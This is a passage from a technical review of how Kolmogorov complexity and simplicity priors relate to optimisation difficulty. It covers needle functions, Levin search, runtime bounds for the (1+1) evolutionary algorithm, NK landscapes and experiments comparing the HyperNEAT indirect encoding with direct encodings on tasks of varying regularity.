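That mean is enormous only because needle functions take so long to search. They occur with a probability of about 2^(−100) under this prior, so the figure does not describe a typical search. The theorem sets no such limit on the median.

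Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity is not a sufficient measure of how hard a function is to optimise, and that a different criterion is needed. They contrast optimisation with predicting the next item in a sequence, where methods based on the same prior are optimal in a certain theoretical sense. A predictor is shown the next item whatever it guesses, but a search gives function values only at the points it chooses, so it has to divide its evaluations between learning about the function and trying the point that looks best.

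### When the average case is as bad as the worst

Needles are one example of a general problem with averages under this prior. Li and Vitanyi had already proved that, for any algorithm that always finishes, the average running time under the universal distribution is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

A short program can find an algorithm's slowest input of any given length. It runs the algorithm on every input of that length and prints the first one that takes the longest. Because the program has a fixed length, the input it prints has at least a fixed share of the probability. The average running time is therefore at least that share of the worst-case time, and it can never exceed the worst-case time.

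Regularity in the input doesn't help an algorithm that is slow on that kind of regularity. Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. On a list of n items in random order, it takes time proportional to n log n on average. Its worst case is proportional to n² and typically occurs when the list is already sorted or nearly so. Such lists have short descriptions, so the universal distribution gives them a lot of weight, which raises the average to the order of n². Li and Vitanyi note that the lists computers sort in practice are often nearly sorted too, which is why programmers prefer methods with a good worst case.

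Everitt and colleagues apply the same argument to search. For any computable search method, a short program can try the method on every possible function and print one on which it does worst. That program is roughly as long as the method's code plus a constant. If the code has 100 bits, the worst function has a probability on the order of 2^(−100), so the expected number of evaluations is at least that fraction of |X|.

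The argument is much weaker when success means finding a good point. Suppose the measure is the chance of failing to find a point in the top 1 per cent within 459 evaluations. The worst possible value is 1, however large the search space is, so the theorem implies only that the chance of failure is at least something like 2^(−100), which is too small to matter in practice.

### Simple problems and simple optima

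The negative results concern the complexity of the objective. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter look at the complexity of the solution instead. Their recipe of generating, scoring and sorting all the candidates also works for candidates other than the best. To pick out the candidate x in place r of the sorted list, one only has to add a description of r:

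K(x) ≤ K(X) + K(f) + K(r) + constant

All the complexities are measured given the problem size n. The best candidate has rank r = 1, which takes almost no bits to describe. The last rank is also easy to describe, so the best and worst candidates of a simple problem are both simple. Candidates in the middle can be complex, because most of the middle ranks are long, patternless numbers.

The bound allows four combinations of problem and solution. In these examples the candidates are strings of n bits.

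| Problem | Best candidate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | Count the ones; the best string is all ones |
| Simple | Looks complex but has a short program | Match as many as possible of the first n binary digits of π |
| Complex | Complex | Match as many as possible of n coin flips |
| Complex | Simple | Add up arbitrary positive weights for pairs of ones; the best string is all ones |

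The optimum in the π example only looks complex, since the bound rules out a truly complex optimum for a simple problem. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022), an earlier paper with the same bound, suggests that chaotic systems in nature may also produce optima that only look complex.

RNA folding is a natural example of a complex problem with a simple solution. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and it tends to fold into the shape with the lowest energy. A random sequence takes many bits to describe, so finding its lowest-energy shape is a complex problem. Yet many random sequences fold into the same few simple shapes.

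Dingle and Hutter also propose a test for whether a complex problem has a complex solution. They divide the length of the problem's description when the best candidate is known by its length when it is not. If the ratio is close to 0, the best candidate contains most of the information in the problem and must be complex. They argue that if the ratio is close to 1, the best candidate must be simple.

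This last step fails for one of their own examples, the assignment of n people to n jobs. With 1,000 people and random suitability scores of 10 bits each, the problem takes about 10 million bits to describe. A typical best assignment takes about 8,500 bits, the maximum for an assignment of that size. Knowing the assignment shortens the description of the problem by less than 0.1 per cent, so the ratio is above 0.999 even though the solution is complex. The number of bits saved is a better guide than the ratio, because it equals the complexity of the best candidate up to a small error.

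### Trying short descriptions first

If the best candidate is likely to be simple, it makes sense to try simple candidates early. Dingle and Hutter propose drawing candidates at random according to their algorithmic probability, which is the universal distribution applied to candidates instead of functions. Each draw produces the best candidate x* with a probability of about 2^(−K(x*)), so the expected number of draws is about

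2^(K(x*))

Uniform sampling from strings of n bits needs 2^n draws on average to find the best string. If n is 300 and the best string has a 30-bit description, a proposal distribution that favors strings with short descriptions reduces the expected number of draws from 2^300 to about a billion. If the best string is incompressible, its complexity is at most n plus a constant, so the proposal needs at most a constant factor more draws than uniform sampling. One can therefore use it without knowing in advance whether the solution is simple.

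Because the draws do not depend on the scores, the method would find a needle at the all-ones string as quickly as the maximum of the counting-ones function. For the same reason, it needs about 2^300 draws to match 300 coin flips, while a search that flips one bit at a time and keeps the improvements needs 301 evaluations.

Dingle and Hutter count only the draws, not the computing needed to produce them. Approximations of K may be slow or inaccurate. Even running random programs is not straightforward, because some never stop.

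The best candidate may count as simple only because a short program can find it by scoring and sorting all the candidates. For 300-bit strings, that program would have to carry out 2^300 evaluations before printing anything. Sampling by algorithmic probability would then find the answer in a few draws only because one of those draws included an exhaustive search. Sampling really saves evaluations only if some short program also produces the candidate quickly.

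### Levin search and the cost of running programs

Levin search takes running time into account. It applies to problems in which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, such as finding an input y for which a known function g gives a required output x. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the method runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct answer.

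If a program of l bits solves the problem, the search finishes within

2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

A simple schedule runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on. The sequence begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. A better schedule works in phases and gives shorter programs more time in each phase.

For any one program, the factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem. Levin used this in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* to prove that every problem of this kind has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term. But the constant can be large enough to make the algorithm impractical. Suppose a 30-bit program needs a million steps to produce and check an answer, and the computer performs a billion steps a second. Levin search would take up to 12 days. For a 50-bit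 program with the same running time, it could take 35,000 years.

Dingle and Hutter list three differences between their proposal and Levin search. Their method looks for a maximum instead of an answer that can be checked, ignores running time, and samples programs at random, whereas Levin search goes through them systematically. Because of the first difference, a search can find the maximum early with no way to confirm that nothing better exists. Schmidhuber's speed prior can remove the second difference by giving lower probability to candidates that take a long time to compute, so that a short program that runs an exhaustive search loses its advantage.

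The search is also faster in a programming language in which useful programs are short. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) examines Levin's guarantees when a large language model replaces the universal computer. If such a model gave a working program a probability of one in a thousand, a search that divided its time among programs in proportion to their probabilities would take about 1,000 times as long as running that program alone, however many bits the program contained.

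### Whether the exponential cost is avoidable

Levin's result is an upper limit on search time, so a cleverer search might be much faster. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a lower limit for searches that look for a program to generate a given sequence and learn about each candidate only from its score. Evolutionary methods and Levin search are both searches of this kind.

Search is difficult when several parts of a program must all change together before the score improves. If there are κ such parts, each with d possible settings, and only one combination improves the score, the search may need on the order of (d − 1)^κ evaluations. With eight settings and ten parts, that is about 280 million.

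Silva proves that each bit of structural knowledge built into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. With no such knowledge, the number of evaluations approaches 2^K, where K is the complexity of the target sequence. This matches the main factor in Levin's limit. The proof assumes that candidates are scored only on whether they reproduce the sequence exactly, and that a single program as complex as the search space does so. This makes the objective a needle function over programs, so the result describes the worst case, and many real targets will be easier.

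A method that uses more than the score can avoid the limit. In one of Silva's examples, the program contains k unknown binary choices, and every wrong combination scores zero. A search that uses only the score needs about 2^(k−1) evaluations on average. But a few arithmetic operations per choice are enough to work out all the choices from the first number in the target sequence. Silva's system combines such shortcuts with ordinary search. For 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, it found a program that compressed the data and predicted held-out terms. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and the successes covered 606 of 2,095 distinct targets, or 29 per cent.

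### Why a fast search can have a slow average

Everitt and colleagues find that search remains slow on average under the universal distribution, while Dingle and Hutter find that a search based on the same distribution can be exponentially faster than random sampling. Both results are correct, and needle functions show why they are compatible.

Under the universal distribution, the needle is at point x with probability about 2^(−K(x)), up to constant factors, and sampling by algorithmic probability finds it there in about 2^(K(x)) draws. Each point contributes the product of these two numbers to the average number of draws, and that product is about the same for every point. The contributions of all |X| points therefore add up to an average proportional to |X|, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires.

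The search is therefore fast when the needle is at a simple address, and simple addresses are individually the most probable. But nearly all addresses are complex, and these account for almost all of the average search time, because each takes long enough to find to offset its low probability.

"Simple" also means different things in the two papers. Needle functions get their weight in the prior because their descriptions are short compared with their full tables of scores. But describing a needle's random location takes as many bits as describing the solution itself, so Dingle and Hutter's bound puts no useful limit on the optimum's complexity. A designer who wants a simple solution needs an objective whose description is short compared with that of a single candidate.

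Even then, only a search that favours simple candidates benefits. A needle at the all-ones string has a short description on either scale, but an evolutionary algorithm that starts from a random string and flips bits at random gets no signal until it lands on the needle.

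## Objectives of equal description length and unequal difficulty

A needle function gives an evolutionary algorithm no guidance, but another objective with the same best string and an equally long description can guide the search at every step. An engineer therefore cannot predict from description length alone how many evaluations the algorithm will need to find the best string.

### Two objectives built from one string

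Suppose z is a string of 20 bits chosen by coin flips. The distance function scores a string x as minus the number of bits in which x differs from z, so z scores 0 and the string with every bit flipped scores −20. The needle function scores z as 1 and every other string as 0.

A program for either function must contain z, which takes about 20 bits, and a fixed rule for turning z into scores. A short program can also convert either table into the other by finding the highest-scoring string and applying the other rule to it. The complexities of the two functions therefore differ by at most a constant, however long the strings are. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* classifies the distance function as complex because its description grows with the length of z, and by that standard the needle function is equally complex.

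Flipping one bit at a time solves the distance function in at most 21 evaluations, just as it does for counting ones. Each flip reveals one bit of z, which halves the number of strings that z could be. On the needle function, a failed evaluation rules out only the string just tried, so every method needs about 524,000 evaluations on average. With 100 bits, the distance function takes at most 101 evaluations, while the needle function takes about 6 × 10^29 on average.

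### How long a simple evolutionary algorithm takes

Most of the theory concerns the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a single string and flips each bit of a copy with probability 1/n. Because this algorithm treats zeros and ones alike, moving the best string from all ones to z does not affect its behaviour, as *A Lower Bound Analysis of Population-based Evolutionary Algorithms for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (2016) points out. It therefore solves the distance function as quickly as the counting-ones function.

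When i bits are wrong, a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else with probability at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is then at most en/i evaluations. Adding these bounds from i = n down to i = 1 gives roughly e × n × ln n evaluations, and for 20 bits the sum is at most 196.

A linear function gives each bit a weight and adds up the weights of the bits that are 1. If the weights are random positive numbers of 1,000 bits each, the function on 20-bit strings takes about 20,000 bits to describe, a thousand times as many as z. But because every weight is positive, the best string is always all ones, and flipping one bit at a time finds it in 21 evaluations.

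Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998; journal version 2002) proved in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* that the (1+1) algorithm takes O(n ln n) expected steps on every linear function, whatever its weights. That is at most some constant times n ln n for all large enough n. The result is less obvious for this algorithm because it sometimes flips several bits at once and may give up many lightly weighted ones for a heavily weighted one. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the heaviest bit outweighs all the others together. Witt (2013), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of a Randomized Search Heuristic*, sharpened the bound to e × n × ln n plus a term proportional to n, which has the same leading term as the expected time for counting ones.

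No function with a single best string is much easier than this for the (1+1) algorithm. On every such function, the algorithm needs at least some constant times n ln n evaluations on average, because it must flip each initially wrong bit at least once, and that takes this many evaluations.

A function can take a million bits to describe and still be easy to climb. One such function scores each of the 1,048,576 strings by twice its number of ones, plus one if a coin flipped for that string came up heads. The coin flips make up nearly all of the description. Changing a zero to a one always raises the score, because it adds two and the coins can take away at most one. Functions with this property are called monotone. *Hardest Monotone Functions for Evolutionary Algorithms* (Kaufmann, Larcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jansen proved the (1+1) algorithm needs at most on the order of n^1.5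 evaluations on any monotone function, and that other researchers have since improved his bound.

A deceptive function can be far harder than any of these and have a far shorter description. One example scores each string by its number of zeros, except the all-ones string, which scores n + 1. Every single-bit improvement leads away from this optimum unless the string is already one bit from it. The (1+1) algorithm almost always ends up at the all-zeros string, where the only improvement left is to flip all n bits in one step. For 20 bits, this has a probability of 1 in 20^20, so the expected wait is about 10^26 evaluations, compared with about a million for picking strings at random.

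On the other hand, the all-zeros string is the second best of more than a million candidates, scoring 20 out of a possible 21. If success means finding a good string, this function is as easy to search as the function that counts ones.

| Function on 20-bit strings | Description, apart from a fixed rule | Flipping one bit at a time | (1+1) algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to z | 20 bits | 21 evaluations | under 200 on average |
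| Needle at z | 20 bits | almost always fails | over 500,000 on average |
| Deceptive function | none | almost always fails | about 10^26 on average |
| Linear, with random 1,000-bit weights | about 20,000 bits | 21 evaluations | order of n ln n |
| Twice the ones, plus coin flips | about 1 million bits | 21 evaluations | at most order of n^1.5 |

A few bits of description can move a function from one end of this range to the other. Droste and colleagues introduced a function with adjustable difficulty, which *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) uses as a benchmark. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left. It then drops, and only the all-ones string scores higher than this peak, so the algorithm has to flip k particular bits at once. For 20-bit strings, specifying k takes at most five bits. The search takes about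 1,000 evaluations if k is 2, about 19,000 if k is 3 and about 7 million if k is 5. If k is 20, the function is deceptive from start to finish.

Droste and colleagues also found a polynomial of degree 2 that takes the (1+1) algorithm exponential time to optimize, which several other researchers had not expected. Scoring a 20-bit string as (number of ones − 9.5)² has the same effect. The all-ones string scores 110.25 and the all-zeros string 90.25, but about 40 per cent of runs end up at the all-zeros string. Those runs make the average time extremely long, although most runs finish quickly. Restarting the algorithm from a new random string would solve the problem, so a huge expected time does not always mean an objective is hard in practice.

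### NK landscapes

Linear functions are easy because each bit has a preferred value that does not depend on the other bits. The effect of a mutation, by contrast, often depends on which other mutations are present. In 1932 Sewall Wright described evolution as movement on a fitness landscape, in which neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation and height represents reproductive success. Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets researchers vary how strongly the parts of a genotype interact in such a landscape.

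*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) defines the model for strings of n bits. Each bit has a table of fitness contributions, and the values of that bit and K others select one entry from it. The fitness of a string is the sum of the n selected entries. (K here is a number of bits, not Kolmogorov complexity.) K + 1 bits can take 2^(K+1) combinations of values, so the tables together have n × 2^(K+1) entries.

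| K | Entries in the tables, for n = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 160 |
| 5 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 40,960 |
| 19 | 20,971,520 |

The last row has 20 times as many entries as there are strings, so listing the fitness of every string directly would be shorter.

With K = 0, the function is linear and has one peak, provided that no bit's two entries are equal. With K = 19 and random entries, flipping any bit changes all 20 contributions, so neighbouring strings have unrelated scores. A string is a local optimum if it has the highest score among itself and its 20 neighbours. The chance of this is 1/21, so there are about 50,000 local optima on average.

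Description length and the number of local optima both rise with K in this family, but the description is long only because the entries are random. An objective with a short description can also have many local optima, so description length is not a reliable predictor of difficulty. Suppose the 20 bits form ten pairs, and each pair adds 2 if it is 11, 1 if it is 00, and 0 otherwise. This pair function has a description of constant length and needs only K = 1, but every string whose pairs are all 00 or 11 is a local optimum, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 local optima.

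Going from 00 to 11 takes two changes that are each harmful alone but helpful together. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. A landscape cannot have several peaks without it, but Kaznatcheev notes that it does not guarantee them, because a third change may open a path with no harmful steps.

### Simple landscapes with exponentially long climbs

The familiar way for a search to fail is to get stuck on a local peak, but a search may also take exponentially long to reach any peak, even when there is only one. Kaznatcheev proved that this can happen on NK landscapes with K = 2, where n tables of eight entries each define the whole function. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path to a peak from certain starting points is exponentially long.

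His proof translates weighted 2-SAT into an NK landscape so that uphill paths in one correspond exactly to uphill paths in the other. In weighted 2-SAT, one sets true-or-false variables to satisfy weighted conditions on pairs of them. The translation also shows that finding a local peak with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems that ask for a local optimum. If some problem in that class has no fast algorithm, as most researchers believe, then no evolutionary process can reach a local peak quickly on every such landscape, even with large populations and sexual recombination.

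The result covers the worst landscapes, whose table entries may need long descriptions. A later construction by Kaznatcheev, described in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), produces long climbs from a short description by applying one rule repeatedly. It starts with a single-peaked landscape in which a climber who always moves to the best neighbour needs k steps from the all-zeros string. Adding two bits in a prescribed way produces another single-peaked landscape, in which the climb takes 2(k + 1) steps. If the first landscape counts the ones in two bits, the climb takes 2 steps. It then takes 6 steps for four bits, 14 for six, 2,046 for 20 and about 2 × 10^15 for 100.

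Choosing uphill steps at random instead of taking the steepest one does not always help. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper gives single-peaked landscapes on which the expected number of random uphill steps needed to reach the peak grows roughly as e^(c·n^(1/3)) for some constant c, although every point has a path to the peak of fewer than n steps.

Some objectives have no short uphill path from a given start, however cleverly the steps are chosen. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, show that this can happen even when interactions are very sparse. They use a graph that connects two bits if they appear in the same term of the objective. If the graph is a tree, no climb on n bits takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 210 for 20 bits. Pathwidth measures how far other graphs depart from this simple case. It is roughly the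 number of bits one has to keep track of at once when going through the terms from one end to the other. They construct an objective of pathwidth three for which every uphill path from one particular starting string is exponentially long. The objective is a chain of similar eight-bit blocks whose weights follow fixed formulas, so its description is also short.

The theorem applies only to searches that start from that string and move uphill one bit at a time. A method that uses the objective's individual terms can find the best string quickly. It moves along the chain and stores the best score so far for each combination of the few bits it is tracking. With pathwidth three, there are at most 16 combinations at a time. The objective is therefore simple to describe and easy for this method to solve, but very hard for a local search from the wrong starting point.

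### Better predictors than description length

One alternative is the correlation, over all strings, between a string's score and the number of bits it shares with the best string. This correlation is exactly 1 for the distance function, about 0.004 for the needle function on 20 bits, and almost −1 for the deceptive function. It matches the order of difficulty for the (1+1) algorithm and, unlike description length, separates the distance and needle functions.

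The correlation fails to predict difficulty for linear functions with very unequal weights. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8, …, it is about √(3/n), which is 0.39 for 20 bits and 0.05 for 1,000. Yet by Witt's bound, the (1+1) algorithm takes about as long as it does with equal weights. The algorithm only checks which of two scores is higher, whereas the correlation also depends on how far apart they are.

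The number of local optima is no more reliable as a predictor of difficulty. The pair function has 1,024 of them, but the (1+1) algorithm escapes from each by flipping two particular bits, and finds the best string in a couple of thousand evaluations. The deceptive function has only two local optima but takes about 10^26 evaluations. Valley width, the number of bits that must change at once to reach a higher score, explains this difference much better, but it doesn't predict the difficulty of single-peaked landscapes with exponentially long climbs, which have no valleys to cross.

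In *The SLO Hierarchy of pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Dang and Lehre (2025) study classes of functions with sparse local optima (SLO). Two numbers define each class, one for how sparse the deceptive regions are and one for how dense the valleys are.

For any intermediate values of these numbers, every method in a broad family of elitist algorithms, which always keep the best candidates found so far, as the (1+1) algorithm does, takes exponentially long on some function in the class. For a wide range of values, some non-elitist evolutionary algorithms solve every function in the class in polynomial time. They choose parents by rank or through small tournaments, so lower-scoring strings sometimes have offspring and the population can spread across a valley. The classification is more informative than a single difficulty score because it predicts which kind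 of method will succeed.

### Where complexity and hardness part

Borenstein and Poli directly examined the link between Kolmogorov complexity and optimisation in 2006. Everitt and colleagues cite them among several authors who report that a function's complexity is not perfectly related to how easy it is to search. Borenstein and Poli judge a search by the number of evaluations it needs to find the maximum. On this measure, needle functions are simple but hard to search, while linear functions with random weights are complex but easy to search.

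An objective can be almost entirely patternless and still have a best string that a particular method finds quickly. Among functions that give every 20-bit string a different score, any given method finds the best string within 21 evaluations on about one function in 50,000. Specifying one function out of the full set takes about 19 million bits. Once the method is known, specifying one of the functions it solves within 21 evaluations takes only about 16 bits fewer.

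Any predictor based on a sample of scores can also fail to distinguish an easy function from a hard one. The deceptive function on 20 bits differs from a function that simply counts zeros at only one string, which a sample of 1,000 random strings has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including. If the sample misses that string, the scores are identical and the predictor must give both functions the same rating. Yet the (1+1) algorithm solves the zero-counting function in under 200 evaluations and needs about 10^26 for the deceptive one. The correlation with distance would separate them, but calculating it requires knowing the best string.

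In this case, someone who can read the code would spot the exception immediately. For more complicated objectives, the full description may not be enough. Even for NK landscapes with K = 2, deciding whether any string scores above a given value is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Kaznatcheev also listed as an open problem whether there is a quick way to tell if a landscape has more than one peak.

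## Evolutionary experiments with regular and irregular targets

An evolutionary algorithm benefits from a simple target only if it tends to try simple candidates. The (1+1) algorithm has no such tendency, so when the score is the distance to a target string, it finds a patternless string as quickly as the string of all ones. Other evolutionary methods store candidates in a way that makes regular ones much more common. In experiments, these methods did better on regular targets, but in several cases the benefit appeared only when most of the target was regular.

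### Direct and indirect encoding

In evolutionary search, mutations change the stored description of a candidate (the genotype), while the objective scores the candidate itself (the phenotype). A direct encoding has one gene for each part of the phenotype, so a neural network with 800 connection weights needs 800 genes, each affecting only one weight. An indirect encoding stores a short program that generates the whole phenotype, so a single mutation can change many parts together. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* (Clune, 2010) gives the example of the human body, in which about 25,000 genes produce trillions of cells.

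HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding from 2007, evolves neural networks whose neurons have positions on grids. Its genotype is a small network of mathematical functions that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers produces all the weights. A sine function in the genotype makes the weights repeat across the grid, and a bell curve makes them symmetric. A genotype that ignores the coordinates gives every connection the same weight.

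HyperNEAT starts with small genotypes and gradually adds functions, so it tries simple patterns first. This resembles sampling candidates by algorithmic probability, but HyperNEAT builds patterns from only a few functions of position. Some patterns with short descriptions in an ordinary programming language may therefore be hard for it to build.

### Matching a set of weights

Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, compared HyperNEAT with direct encodings on three tasks whose regularity they could adjust. They call a structure more regular if its description can be compressed more. Their main control was FT-NEAT, which evolves every weight separately but otherwise works like HyperNEAT.

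In the first task, the search has to reproduce the weights of a given network. The network connects nine inputs to nine outputs, so it has 81 weights, each between −3 and 3. If P_i is the candidate's i-th weight and T_i is the target's, the candidate's closeness to the target is

closeness = Σ_i (6 − |P_i − T_i|)

The score is 2 to the power of the closeness, so reducing the total error by 1 doubles the score. Apart from this scaling, the objective is a distance function with numbers in place of bits.

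The experimenters varied the target's regularity by giving one common value to a chosen share of its weights, in random positions, and drawing the others at random. A more regular target shortens the description of both the objective and its best solution. The table assumes each weight takes 10 bits to write down, and counts the bits needed to list the exceptions and their positions.

| Share of weights with the common value | Description of the target | Better method after 1,000 generations |
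|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 bits | HyperNEAT |
| 90% | about 125 bits | no significant difference |
| 80% | about 225 bits | FT-NEAT |
| 50% | about 500 bits | FT-NEAT |
| 0% | 810 bits | FT-NEAT |

Each level of regularity had ten runs, and each run evolved 1,000 candidates for 1,000 generations. FT-NEAT did equally well at every level, as one would expect of a method that adjusts each weight separately. HyperNEAT did better on more regular targets, but its final scores were no better at 30 per cent regularity than at zero.

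The ranking of the two methods also changed over the course of the runs. After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead wherever at least 60 per cent of the weights had the common value. It found that value quickly but failed to produce the exceptions over the following hundreds of generations. FT-NEAT kept improving and overtook it on all but the two most regular versions. Regularity therefore helped HyperNEAT over a wide range if success means getting a fairly good network quickly, but HyperNEAT ended up closer to the target than FT-NEAT only when there were no exceptions.

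HyperNEAT probably has difficulty because exceptions are hard to express in its encoding. An ordinary program can identify one of 81 connections with about 6 bits and then specify its weight. HyperNEAT has to combine smooth or repeating functions of position until they change that weight without changing its neighbours. A target that is 90 per cent regular is therefore still highly compressible, but much less simple for HyperNEAT.

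### Copying bits

In the second task, bit mirroring, each input is paired with an output, and the network must copy the input's value, 1 or −1, to that output. With 7 × 7 grids of inputs and outputs, there are 2,401 possible connections. In the ideal network, 49 connections have positive weights, one for each input, and the other 2,352 weights are zero. The weights interact in this task, because a correct new connection may not improve the score while wrong connections to the same output outweigh it.

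The partners were most regular when each was directly opposite its input, in the same row and column. Clune and colleagues first moved a growing share of the partners to random columns, and then to random rows as well. HyperNEAT solved the most regular version perfectly in eight of ten runs, but its scores fell quickly as the columns became less regular. Constraining the columns improved HyperNEAT's scores significantly only when at least 60 per cent of the partners were constrained, and the same was true of the rows. Again, FT-NEAT's scores did not depend on either kind of regularity.

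HyperNEAT stayed ahead on the 7 × 7 grids even with completely random partners, although Clune's dissertation reports one intermediate version on which the lead was not significant. HyperNEAT kept its lead because the random targets were still regular in one way. Every input needed one connection switched on and 48 switched off. Listing the 49 partners takes at most 275 bits, about 11 per cent of the 2,401 bits needed to specify each connection separately. On a 3 × 3 grid, the same calculation gives 29 bits out of 81, or 35 per cent.

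Smaller grids should therefore favour the direct encoding, and they mostly did in a further experiment with 40 runs per grid size. As the grid got smaller, HyperNEAT's lead shrank and then it fell behind, although the trend reversed at the smallest size. Clune says he found it hard to invent problems irregular enough to give the direct encoding an advantage.

### Teaching a robot to walk

The third task was to control a simulated robot with four legs and 12 joints. The score was 2^(d²), where d is the greatest distance the robot reached in six simulated seconds. This specification is short, but the objective also depends on the robot's physics. Nobody knows the best controller, so success here means finding a good one.

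Researchers had often failed to evolve a controller for all the legs at once. Many instead evolved a controller for a single leg and copied it to the others with a shift in timing, so a person had to notice the regularity and build it in. The experiment tested whether HyperNEAT could find the regularity unaided. To make the task less regular, the experimenters gave some joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction, so identical commands moved the legs differently.

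Clune reports 50 runs per method with each of 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints. A second control was NEAT, a direct encoding that can also add neurons. HyperNEAT clearly beat both controls with no faulty joints and with one. With eight, FT-NEAT's lead over HyperNEAT was significant, but NEAT's was not. With 12, NEAT's lead over HyperNEAT was significant, and FT-NEAT's was just short of significance (p = 0.066).

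This is weaker evidence about regularity than the first two tasks provide, because the faults also lowered the scores of the direct encodings. One cause, Clune suggests, is that many evolved weights sit at the largest or smallest permitted value. This helps the legs move together by accident, but correcting a faulty joint requires either an intermediate value, which is harder to hit, or a value outside the permitted range.

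The robots' behaviour shows more directly how HyperNEAT benefited. In videos of the best robot from each run without faults, all 50 HyperNEAT gaits were regular. Usually all four legs moved together, or three did and the fourth moved in the opposite phase. With the direct encodings, most robots flailed and tripped, although a few coordinated their legs. These were Clune's judgements, but recordings of the joint angles are consistent with them. The HyperNEAT gaits also generalised better. When the simulation continued beyond the six seconds used in evolution, only HyperNEAT robots stayed upright.

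Clune, Ofria and Pennock found an even narrower advantage in an earlier test, *How generative encodings fare on less regular problems* (2008). The indirect encoding was significantly better only at very high levels of regularity, and it fell behind the direct encoding as regularity decreased. The decline was not linear, so making a target twice as compressible does not necessarily double the benefit.

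### Adding exceptions to a pattern

A natural way to describe a mostly regular object is to state the rule and then list the exceptions. HybrID, a method that Clune and his colleagues developed, searches in the same order. It first runs HyperNEAT to find a regular pattern of weights, then switches to FT-NEAT, which adjusts those weights one by one.

On the first task, Clune and colleagues made the switch after 100 generations. HybrID then beat both of its components in the early generations on targets that were mostly regular with some exceptions. On the walking task, it beat HyperNEAT at every level, and its lead generally grew with the number of faulty joints. They conclude that, across the three tasks, HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and did better on those with some irregularity.

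The combination matters in practice if Helms and Clune are right, in *Improving HybrID*, that most real problems are mostly regular with some irregularities. A designer could then use the regularity without relying on it entirely. But after the switch, each weight has its own gene, and a single mutation can no longer improve the whole pattern. Switching too early could therefore leave the search with a poor pattern that is hard to replace.

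### How simple the standard tasks were

HyperNEAT's good results on regular tasks would be less impressive if those tasks needed only trivial patterns. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT*, van den Berg and Whiteson (2013) looked for the smallest genotype that could solve each of several HyperNEAT benchmark tasks. One hidden node, a function placed between the genotype's inputs and its output, was enough for every task. When they made the tasks harder, performance fell quickly, and HyperNEAT failed on the variants that required more complex patterns.

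They trace the failures to fracture, where the correct output changes abruptly between neighbouring situations. Even modest fracture required quite complex genotypes, which HyperNEAT had difficulty finding. On this view, the irregular targets in Clune's experiments are an extreme case of fracture, and HyperNEAT's limitations are more severe than those experiments suggested.

Fracture and incompressibility are different properties. A chessboard pattern changes at every step but has a very short description, while a smooth curve can have many arbitrary coefficients and so need a long description. HyperNEAT is biased toward patterns that it can produce with a few of its functions, and these are only some of the compressible ones. The experiments therefore support the claim that such patterns are easier for HyperNEAT to evolve, but not the broader claim that compressible targets are easier in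 general.

### Why random mutations favour simple forms

HyperNEAT's designers chose functions that produce regular patterns, but evolution can favour simple forms even when nobody builds in such functions. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this by comparing genotypes to random computer programs, which print strings with short descriptions far more often than other strings.

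A symmetric structure repeats the same parts, so fewer of its genes have to take particular values. The remaining genes can vary, which means that many genotypes produce the same structure. Johnston and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability P(p) that a random genotype produces the phenotype p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(p) − b)

Here K̃(p) is a computable estimate of the phenotype's complexity, and a and b are constants for the system. The bound holds for systems that have many more genotypes than phenotypes and use fairly simple rules to turn a genotype into a phenotype. Under this bound, a simple phenotype can be common but doesn't have to be.

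Simulations tested the idea using square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. The genotype specifies which sides of which tiles can bind, and K̃ is the smallest number of different binding sites that can produce a given shape. Every shape made of 16 tiles received the same maximum score. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn. They made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes in 50,000 evolutionary runs, around 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

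All 16-tile shapes scored equally, so symmetric ones were common because mutations produced them often, not because selection favored them. Each shape appeared about as often when genotypes were sampled at random, without selection.

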